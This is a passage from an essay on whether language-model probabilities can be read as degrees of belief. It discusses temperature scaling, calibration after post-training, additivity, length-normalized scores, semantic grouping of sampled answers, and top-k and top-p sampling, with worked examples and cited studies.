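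On more ordinary questions, confidence and accuracy are close at T = 1. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at that temperature, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of up to 72 billion parameters from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. For such models, confidence roughly matches accuracy at T = 1, which is also the temperature used in the training loss. This does not prove that the number is a credence, but a rival reading would lose this match with accuracy.

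### What post-training changes

The argument is weaker for models that have gone through post-training, which are the ones most people use. Training on examples of good responses still uses cross-entropy, but reinforcement learning does not. If reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty of b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pretrained distribution, the optimal model multiplies each output's pretrained probability by exp(reward ÷ b) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose "Yes" had a probability of 0.75 after pretraining and gets 1 point more reward than "No". With b = 0.5, the odds rise from 3 to 3 × e² ≈ 22, which is a probability of 0.96. With b = 1, the probability would be 0.89.

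Reinforcement learning still has a training temperature, since the model has to produce its outputs at some temperature. But the ideal probabilities at that temperature no longer match any frequency. They depend on the pretrained model, how much more reward one answer earns than another, and a penalty the developers chose.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B (2023). The pretrained version and a version trained further on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version that then went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, was much less well calibrated. The argument from the loss predicts this result, because only the last step didn't use a proper scoring rule. But a comparison within one family of models can't rule out other explanations, such as the choice of training data. Many of the other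 post-trained models in the study were also miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) for the earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also treats it as established that training on preferences can substantially change a model's confidence.

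If the probabilities at T = 1 are still the model's credences after post-training, then these models have become overconfident. One could say instead that post-training left their credences mostly unchanged but changed how the output reflects them. On that view, we should undo this change before reading off the number.

### Fitting the temperature to accuracy

The usual way to undo it is temperature scaling, which sets the temperature so that the model's confidence best matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularized the method for networks that classify images and documents. They left the trained network unchanged and chose the temperature that gave the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples not used in training. For a 110-layer network that sorts small images into 100 categories, this cut the calibration error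 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested the calibration of probabilistic predictions by fitting the equivalent of a temperature and checking whether it differed from 1.

Guo and colleagues' networks were overconfident even though they were trained with cross-entropy at T = 1. A proper scoring rule favors accurate probabilities on average over new cases, but once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss on them further just by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images got worse. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models avoid this because their developers monitor the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers mostly care about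 the number of errors. The argument for reading the probabilities at the training temperature therefore depends on how training went as well as on the loss function.

If one has to adjust a model's confidence, there is some reason to do it with a temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is normally the closest to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence. But a temperature can't in general reverse the effect of reinforcement learning. In the example with b = 0.5, the reward multiplied the odds by 7.4, whereas a temperature raises them to a power. A temperature of about 2.8 would bring "Yes" back from 0.96 to 0.75. But on a question where the pretrained model gave "Yes" 0.5, the same reward would raise it to 0.88, and no finite temperature would bring it back to 0.5.

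Experiments also show limits to what changing the temperature can do. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares it with further training, measuring how well the spread of a model's outputs fits a target distribution. No single temperature matched further training on both valid outputs and fit, and for most models the share of valid outputs collapsed above T = 1.5. For ten of twelve models, further training gave a better fit than even the best temperature for each prompt, chosen in hindsight. These experiments tested the distribution of outputs, not the accuracy of answers, so they don't show that temperature scaling fails to calibrate confidence. They do make it less plausible that some other temperature would recover an undistorted distribution.

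### Is the fit a form of charity?

Interpretationists might still like fitting the temperature to accuracy. A good interpretation makes its subject mostly right, and this method seems to extend that charity to degrees of belief. It attributes confidence that the model's record supports, though it doesn't make any more of the model's answers correct, since the top answer stays the same.

In the earlier calibration example, the model got 40 of 50 answers right at a confidence of 0.9 and 30 of 50 at 0.6, so its average confidence was 0.75 and its accuracy was 0.70. Suppose all 100 questions were yes-or-no questions. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes choosing the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. That temperature is about 1.4 here, and it turns 0.9 into 0.83 and 0.6 into 0.57. Minimizing cross-entropy, as Guo and colleagues did,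 gives a temperature of about 1.54, which turns 0.9 into 0.81 and lowers the average confidence to 0.69.

If we define credences by the first of these methods, no model can be overconfident on average about the questions we used for the fit. The second method comes close to the same result but doesn't guarantee it. The finding that post-training makes models overconfident would then no longer be about their credences. A model could still be overconfident about some questions and underconfident about others. In the example, the answers at 0.6 were perfectly calibrated before the fit and slightly underconfident after it.

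Researchers sometimes want to remove average overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling to do this for image classifiers, because differences in their overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. The fitted temperature measures how overconfident the original outputs were, so that information is kept. But the usefulness of the rescaled probabilities for comparing classifiers doesn't show that they are the classifiers' credences.

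Suppose someone says "I'm certain" about many things and is right about 80% of them. She may be overconfident, or she may use "certain" for things she is only fairly sure of. Her accuracy is the same either way, so we need other evidence to decide, such as whether she bets at long odds or bothers to double-check. Charity is a reason to assume at first that she is using the word loosely, but her other behaviour could show that she is overconfident. If we defined her credences by her accuracy, no behaviour could count as evidence of overconfidence.

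The fitted temperature also depends on which questions the tester includes. In the example, it would be about 1.58 with only the first 50 questions and 1 with only the second 50. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets every question right, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches 0, so after an easy quiz the method would put all the probability on the model's top answer to every question. They suggest constraints that prevent this in practice. The fitted temperature also depends on how the model answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested pretrained models that were calibrated when they answered maths questions immediately, and found that they became underconfident when they reasoned first. Correcting this would require a temperature below 1.

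It is hard to accept that the model's credence about Canberra would change because a tester swapped some arithmetic problems for harder ones, even if, as an interpretationist expects, the right account of one belief depends on the rest of the subject's behaviour. Keeling and Street's original worry was about the user's choice of temperature, and the same worry applies to the tester's choice of questions. Fitting the temperature to accuracy is a good way to get useful probabilities out of a model, but it defines the model's credences no better than the training temperature does.

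### What additivity can settle

A good interpretation tries to preserve accuracy, but it should also make the subject mostly consistent. We can test consistency by checking additivity, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For a single yes-or-no question, though, this test can't distinguish between temperatures. If the odds of p are r, the odds of not-p are 1/r, and rescaling turns these into r^(1/T) and its reciprocal, so the two credences sum to 1 at every temperature.

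The temperature makes a difference when there are three mutually exclusive answers. Suppose a tester asks a separate yes-or-no question about each of three cities, exactly one of which is the right answer, and the model's credences at T = 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| City | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Sydney | 0.155 | 0.30 | 0.396 |
| Melbourne | 0.059 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
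| Sum | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Lowering the temperature leaves a credence of one half unchanged and reduces smaller credences, so the sum falls below 1. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. If one of the credences is above one half, a lower temperature raises it, but the others fall by more in total than it rises. For instance, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.69, 0.16 and 0.01 at T = 0.5, which sum to 0.86. If at least three exclusive answers have nonzero credences that sum to 1 at one temperature, they don't sum to 1 at any other temperature.

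It matters that the questions are separate, because if the tester asks the model to choose among the three cities in a single question, the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1 at every temperature. But even if both formats give Canberra 0.5 at T = 1, they disagree at T = 0.5, where the yes-or-no question still gives 0.5 and the choice question gives 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.66.

One additive set of answers would prove little, because some temperature can often make incoherent credences sum to 1 by luck. For example, credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 sum to 0.70 at T = 1 and to 1 at about T = 1.85, but the next set of answers would probably need a different temperature. If a single temperature made the credences additive in case after case, that would be hard to explain as coincidence, and an interpretationist would have a good reason to read the model at that temperature. That reason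 would not depend on the training loss. Even a model that matched its training text perfectly need not be additive across separate questions, since different texts follow different questions.

Qwen, the one model for which the numbers are available, doesn't pass this test. A higher temperature might repair the low sums that Li and colleagues found for its credences in three exclusive labels, but it can't repair the cases where the model favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation, which happened often. Raising the temperature moves each credence towards one half, but no finite temperature brings it there. Credences of 0.11 and 0.42, for example, become 0.26 and 0.46 at T = 2. Two credences below one half therefore sum to less than 1 at every finite temperature, so no temperature makes this model coherent. Additivity can settle the scale only for a model that is additive at some temperature.

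### Rescaling before or after grouping

Several replies can express the same proposition, so one has to add up their probabilities. Anyone who uses a temperature other than the one in training also has to decide whether to rescale the probabilities before or after adding them, because the order can change the result.

Suppose the model gives 0.3 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "It's Canberra" and 0.4 to "Sydney", treating each as a complete reply. At T = 1, Canberra is the more probable answer, by 0.6 to 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, which gives 0.0081, 0.0081 and 0.0256. Canberra's share is then 0.0162 ÷ 0.0418 = 0.39, and Sydney's is 0.61. Adding the two Canberra wordings before rescaling would instead give Canberra 0.84. The reversal happens at any temperature below about 0.42, because sharpening favours the most probable single reply, regardless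 of how many other replies share an answer. Mattei and Loureiro's result that rescaling never changes the top answer applies only to the items being rescaled. Here those items are wordings, so the most probable proposition can still change.

Someone who wants to rescale could group the replies by meaning first, which is probably the better order because credences belong to propositions. But when a user turns down the temperature, the software rescales the token probabilities before anyone has grouped the replies.

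Software applies the temperature to each token in turn, which for replies of several tokens gives a different result from rescaling the probabilities of whole replies. Suppose the reply "Canberra" has a probability of 0.4, and three other replies, each with a probability of 0.2, all start with "It", which therefore has a probability of 0.6 as the first token. At T = 0.5, rescaling whole replies raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.57. Rescaling token by token lowers it to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31, because "It" was the more probable first token. Mattei and Loureiro note that rescaling whole replies is impractical for real models, since it requires summing over every possible text. They also construct a small example in which lowering the temperature token by token makes the resulting texts more varied over part of the temperature range. At the training temperature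 of 1, both methods give the same result because neither changes the probabilities, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities.

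## Does the probability of a whole answer need correcting for length?

Most answers have more than one token, so their probability is a product of token probabilities, like the 0.855 for "David Fincher". For an answer y with tokens y₁ to yₙ after prompt x, the chain rule of probability gives

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose someone asks the made-up model for the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" is one token, "Canberra" three and "Melbourne" four.

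| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.25, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Melbourne | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

By the product, the model favours Sydney. By the geometric mean, which many researchers use to correct for length, it favours Melbourne.

### Why longer answers score lower

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which is above 1, so adding a token never raises it and nearly always lowers it. This fall isn't in itself a mistake, because all possible replies share a total probability of 1 and there are far more long replies than short ones, so most long replies must have tiny probabilities. But part of the fall may be an error. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, mention that the softmax may give too much probability to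 irrelevant tokens at every step. If an answer lost 2% of its probability at each token this way, a four-token answer would keep 92% of its probability and a 50-token answer only 36%.

The case for a correction also depends on whether longer answers are worse. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) checked this for several tasks. With the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of a translation fell steeply with its length, while its quality usually changed little. On grade-school maths problems, longer solutions were less probable and also more often wrong, presumably because harder problems need more steps. A low probability is therefore some evidence that a long solution is wrong, but poor evidence that a long translation is bad.

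### The length-normalized score

The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

s(y) = P(y | x)^(1/n) = exp((1/n) × Σ ln P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)).

For "Canberra" the score is the cube root of 0.2025, or 0.59. Its reciprocal is the perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text.

Vashurin and colleagues trace the correction to machine translation, where Kenton Murray and David Chiang, among others, had noted by 2018 that models give longer outputs disproportionately low probabilities. Researchers then began to use the average log-probability per token to estimate translation quality. The same score became standard for multiple-choice tests, where the highest-scoring option is taken as the model's answer. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to its better results, citing the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses the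 score to measure a model's relative preference for an answer.

Normalizing for length has mixed results on multiple-choice tests. When Holtzman and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3, normalizing raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy school science questions.

The score is not a probability, however useful it may be for choosing answers. At most one of the three cities is the capital, yet their scores add up to 1.5, which violates additivity. Dividing each score by the total gives 0.20, 0.39 and 0.41, which sum to 1, but these numbers would change if the tester added Perth to the list.

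Extending an answer can raise its normalized score. Suppose "Canberra" continues with ", which lies inland", and each of these four tokens has a probability of 0.95. The product falls from 0.20 to 0.16, but the normalized score rises from 0.59 to 0.77. The longer answer makes two claims, and nobody can coherently be more confident of two claims together than of one of them alone.

Length normalization resembles a change of temperature. A temperature of n raises each probability to the power 1/n, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Length normalization also raises each answer's probability to the power 1/n, but it sets n to the answer's length and leaves out the rescaling. Answers of different lengths therefore get different temperatures.

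An answer's length depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the tokenizer had kept "Canberra" whole and the model had given it the same total probability, its normalized score would be 0.20 instead of 0.59. Counting letters instead of tokens would give a third score.

| Unit of length | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word (one each, so the score is the product) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
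| Token | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Letter | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.807 |

Each city comes first in one of the rows. Letter counts don't depend on the tokenizer, but it would be odd if a model's confidence about Australia's capital depended on how many letters the city's name has. Normalizing by tokens also requires deciding whether to count the token that ends the reply. If the model is certain to stop after each name, counting this token leaves the products unchanged but raises the normalized scores to 0.55, 0.67 and 0.68.

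The training loss is a reason to use the product of the token probabilities rather than their geometric mean. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, which equals −ln P, where P is that product. A model that minimized this loss in pretraining would therefore give every text a probability equal to its true frequency, whatever its length. Pretraining does not train the geometric mean to match a frequency.

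Later training can give a reason to correct the product for length. In the formula that Wagner and Abend give for training on example responses, the loss is averaged over the tokens of each response, so each token of a long response counts for less. Suppose two responses are equally common, one with one token and the other with four. The model then minimizes the loss by giving the shorter response a probability of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. The right correction would be to multiply each probability by the response's number of tokens and rescale, rather than take the nth root.

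### One answer in several wordings

A more serious problem is that the product is the probability of only one string, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. One of their examples asks what a man who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but a model may give much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so another option, "Puddle", may get a higher probability.

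Correcting for length doesn't solve this, because wordings of equal length also compete for probability. Wordings that give nearly the same reason can also differ greatly in probability. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times as probable as the second.

The most direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. In the Canberra example, suppose the model also gives 0.10 to "It's Canberra", 0.06 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.02 to "It's Sydney", all as complete replies. Canberra then totals 0.36 and Sydney 0.32, so the correct answer ranks first without any adjustment for length. The totals for mutually exclusive answers also can't add up to more than 1, as long as we count each reply only once.

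Summing assumes that we can list all the wordings and agree on what they mean. The list is rarely complete. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show how much the missing wordings could matter. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other replies together have 0.10. Even if they all meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45. In general, missing wordings can't change the top answer if their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers.

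The bare names of the three cities fail this test. Their total probability is 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for other replies, and Sydney leads Canberra by only 0.10. From these numbers alone, the total for Canberra could be between 0.20 and 0.55. For an answer of several sentences, the range would usually be too wide to be useful, which is one reason to estimate the totals by sampling instead.

Another remedy is to show the model a list of lettered options and ask for the letter of its answer. This also removes differences in length, since each letter is a single token. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried it with six models, including several versions of GPT-3. When the prompt listed the options and included one worked example, the options received nearly all the probability in every model. But two of the models, OPT 30B and a small GPT-3, were most accurate when the prompt contained no options, which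 was also when the options received the least probability.

Giving the model a list of options changes the question, so the resulting numbers are at best its credences assuming that one of the options is right. If the list contained only Sydney and Melbourne, their probabilities would add up to nearly 1, even for a model that almost always wrote "Canberra" when it answered without a list.

Holtzman and colleagues propose a third remedy, which is to divide an answer's probability by the probability it has without the question:

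score(y) = P(y | x) ÷ P(y | x₀),

where x₀ is a short prompt that indicates only the kind of answer wanted. For "The bar closed because", x₀ is just "because". In the Canberra example, x₀ could be "The capital is". Suppose that after this prompt Sydney has a probability of 0.010, Canberra 0.004 and Melbourne 0.006. The scores are then 0.30 ÷ 0.010 = 30 for Sydney, 0.20 ÷ 0.004 = 50 for Canberra and 0.15 ÷ 0.006 = 25 for Melbourne.

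The division is meant to correct for rare wording, but an answer may also have a low probability after x₀ because it is seldom right. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that an answer that fits many questions gets a lower score for that reason alone. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, not how probable the answer ends up. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.001 to 0.05 and of another from 0.5 to 0.9, the first is multiplied by 50 and the second by only 1.8, but we should still be more confident of the second.

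Holtzman and colleagues compared dividing with the product, the normalized score and other ways of choosing answers on 16 test sets, using eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Dividing was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. Length normalization may work for a similar reason. If all tokens were about equally common, longer answers would be less probable without the question, so correcting for length would roughly correct for that probability too. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that dividing generally made the two strongest of their six models less accurate, and they advise against it for models trained to follow instructions.

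It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing competition between wordings. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about causes and effects, so that the model scored one fixed sentence, such as "the bar closed", after each possible cause. With only one string to score, wordings can't compete. If competition had been the main problem, the plain product should have done clearly better on the reversed questions. It did better for four of the eight model sizes, the same for one and worse for three, including the largest, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions were less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, these results only weakly support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition was the primary cause.

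### Which score predicts correct answers?

Recent comparisons mostly test how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect one.

For short answers, using the product or the normalized score makes little difference to the ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compares them as parts of a larger measure on five sets of questions about images. The AUROC never differed by more than 0.01, and each version did better on some sets. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers, where the raw ones become very small.

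The ranking can stay nearly the same while the numbers change a lot. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the product and perplexity had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63 on one benchmark with a small Llama model, but their calibration errors were 0.29 and 0.64. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good AUROC can't show that the scores are the right size to be degrees of belief.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that replacing the normalized score with the probability of the first token affected their comparisons with stated confidence much less than changing the prompt did.

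A credence should also mean the same thing from one question to the next, and this is a difficult standard for the probability of a string to meet. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives an example from grammar. Two models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of closely matched pairs. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences, no score separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical with an AUROC above 0.75, although normalizing for length helped somewhat.

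Some comparisons have also favoured the product because of errors in marking the answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight measures with four models and four sets of questions, and marked the answers by seven rules. The ranking of the measures changed with the rule. Several popular rules count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and tend to mark long answers wrong even when they are right. The product is also lower for long answers, so it seems to predict wrong answers when the mistake is in the marking. Under these rules, length alone was a competitive predictor of correctness. It came last when another language model judged the answers, a method that agreed better with human judges.

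On reasoning problems, length does help predict errors. *TokUR* (2025) reports that normalizing for length lowered the AUROC of the log-probability on three sets of maths problems, and that length alone did well. *UMAS* (2026) covers 20 combinations of a task and a system of several language models working together. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.66, but this fell to 0.56 among answers of similar length. The paper's proposed measure, which uses raw log-probabilities, also got worse when normalized.

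These results are a reason not to normalize for length if the aim is to catch mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the product expresses the model's confidence. A teacher might also find that longer solutions contain more errors, but she wouldn't use a solution's length to measure how sure the student was.

Vashurin and colleagues found that the normalized score doesn't remove the effect of length either. In most of their tests it overcorrected, making longer outputs look more certain. They instead fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the prediction. For summaries and maths problems, where quality does vary with length, they use labelled examples to add that part of the trend back. They measured how much average quality improves as one discards the least certain outputs, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives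 some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Product | Normalized score | Product, trend removed | Normalized score, trend removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English (2014 set) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Finnish to English | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Maths problems | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The product did better than the normalized score on four of the eight translation sets, worse on three and equally well on one. Removing the trend usually helped both. But the corrected score measures only how certain an output looks compared with others of the same length, and it can be negative. Like a fitted temperature, it also depends on the tester's choice of examples. It can help a user decide which translations to check first, but a translation can look unusually certain for its length even if the model would rarely produce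 it.

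## What does the frequency of an answer under repeated sampling measure?

Researchers can estimate the total probability of an answer without seeing token probabilities by asking the model the same question many times in separate conversations and counting the replies. Keeling and Street call this consistency-based estimation. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies to "Who directed Fight Club?", researchers infer that it is about 95% confident in that answer. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer that it is about 40% confident in Fincher.

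### What the count converges on

Suppose the temperature is 1, the software can draw any token, and the model answers without reasoning first. Each run is then an independent draw from the model's distribution over complete replies. By the law of large numbers, the share of runs that give a particular answer converges on the summed probability of all the replies that express it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) counts answers with a program that extracts the answer from each reply. Under these conditions, the sampling frequency only estimates the summed sequence probability, so it depends on the wording of the question just as that probability does.

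The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of runs. For p = 0.75, it is about 0.14 with 10 runs, 0.04 with 100 and 0.014 with 1,000. A hundred runs are enough to distinguish 0.75 from 0.5, but often not enough to rank answers with similar probabilities. In the earlier example, the wordings of "Canberra" had a total probability of 0.36 and those of "Sydney" had 0.32. The standard error of the difference is about 0.08 with 100 runs, so Sydney would appear more often than Canberra in about three in ten such samples. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 100 runs.

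### Grouping the replies by meaning

Sampling works even when a provider hides the token probabilities. It also doesn't require listing every wording of an answer in advance, because one only has to sort the replies that occur.

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out a version that needs only text. One first samples k replies. A second, smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compares them. Two replies go in the same group if each entails the other. The probability of a group is its share of the replies, and the semantic entropy is

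H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C), over all groups C.

Suppose ten replies, all worded differently, include six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. Grouped by city, they have an entropy of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. Without grouping, the entropy would be ln 10 = 2.30, the highest possible value for ten replies, even though most of them agree.

The share of replies in one group, here 0.6 for Canberra, is the candidate for a credence. Researchers use the entropy to detect likely errors, but it isn't a credence in any proposition. It would still be 0.90 if Sydney had six replies and Canberra three, and it is zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

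When token probabilities are available, one can add up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group instead of counting the strings, as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does. Either way, a small sample can miss some answers. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ten replies omit Melbourne 35% of the time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites recent work showing that the usual approximations underestimate semantic entropy, and also cites a correction.

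Some newer methods change how replies are sampled. One steers the model towards replies with different meanings, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) samples at a high temperature to get more varied replies. These changes may expose disagreement that a few ordinary samples would miss. But the frequencies no longer converge on the model's probabilities at temperature one, so a method that detects errors well may estimate those probabilities poorly.

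Counting answers also requires deciding which replies mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this is now the main weakness of these methods. They tested the entailment models on pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence saying that Paris is the French capital. The average similarity was only 0.29 on a scale up to 1. A general-purpose model for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other was a copy with the key fact changed.

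Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that reads the question along with each answer. It improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. They trained it on answers that another language model had marked right or wrong, assuming that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing.

Mistakes in grouping change the credence. If the entailment model splits the six Canberra replies into three short ones and three long ones, Canberra's share falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and ties with Sydney's. Some cases have no clearly correct grouping. "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" entails "Canberra" but not the reverse, so a rule that requires entailment in both directions separates them, although they agree on the capital. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*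 (2026) uses an explicit threshold for this, where lower values require closer agreement. The proposition whose credence we want can guide the choice, since only agreement about the capital matters here. This helps less with hedged replies, and Wagner and Abend ask which event a reply such as "probably heads" should count towards.

### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Software often excludes improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose every answer is a single token and no city outside the top three has a probability above 0.05.

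| Setting | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing excluded | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Top-p with p = 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the last setting, the model answers "Canberra" every time, though the network gives other cities a total probability of 0.46. Keeling and Street object that a user can make the answers as consistent as she likes by changing the settings, so the consistency may reflect her settings more than the model's credence. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model meant to simulate a coin that only slightly favours heads. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model produces heads every time.

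Common settings can also have a large effect on the frequency of an answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, p = 0.95 and k = 20. If the software applies the temperature first, a "Yes" with a probability of 0.75 comes out 86% of the time. A "Yes" with a probability of 0.90 rises to 0.975, which exceeds the p threshold of 0.95 by itself, so "No" never appears.

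Keeling and Street propose sampling at temperature one with top-p set to 1, so that no token is excluded and each is drawn with the probability the model learned. This removes the distortion, but they point out that we still lack a positive reason to think that how often a model gives an answer shows how confident it is.

### Why would frequency track confidence?

We often couldn't infer a person's confidence from how frequently she gives an answer. If someone is 75% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia and we ask her 100 times, she will probably say "Canberra" 100 times. A model's answers vary because software draws them at random, so to infer its credence from their frequency, we need a reason to think the frequency reflects its confidence.

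Perhaps the model gives each answer in proportion to its credence in that answer. Wagner and Abend say that for an agent's predictions to match the true probability of an event, the agent must estimate that probability correctly and choose its predictions at random in proportion to the estimate. We don't need the first condition to measure a credence, since credences can be mistaken. The second is harder to justify, because an agent that wants to be right should give its best guess every time. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that people add some randomness to their predictions, so answering in proportion to one's credence isn't absurd, but we would need evidence that models do it.

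When a model answers directly with a single token, the network does the same computation in every run, and the software then draws the token at random using the probabilities the network produced. The frequency of an answer is therefore evidence of its probability, but not of anything further about the network's stability. A person's answers can vary for a different reason. If she gives different answers on different days, we may suspect that she is unsure and that small disturbances change her answer.

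A more promising approach is to check whether the frequency responds to evidence as a credence should. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of evidence, and measured confidence by sampling, token probability and stated confidence. Good evidence for the correct answer raised confidence by all three measures. Evidence that conflicted with the correct answer did not significantly change confidence as measured by sampling. Explanations that reached the correct answer by guesswork or vague memory slightly raised confidence as measured by sampling and token probability, but did not significantly change stated confidence.

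The rise after good evidence gives some support to reading the frequency as a credence. But the rise after a lucky guess suggests a simpler explanation, that a model is more likely to repeat an answer it has just read, whether or not the text gives a good reason for it. The experiment used older models and the guesses had a small effect, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that, for many pretrained models, the share of samples giving the most common answer roughly matches accuracy. This calibration makes the frequency useful for predicting errors, but the training loss explains the match without assuming that the model draws its answers from its beliefs.

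### Drawing from a known distribution

If a model answered in proportion to its credences, we might expect it to be able to give answers at frequencies that match a known probability. Several experiments test this by describing a random process to the model and asking for one outcome per call. A model that always gave the most likely outcome would be failing to follow the instructions, though the same answer would be sensible if it had been asked for a prediction.

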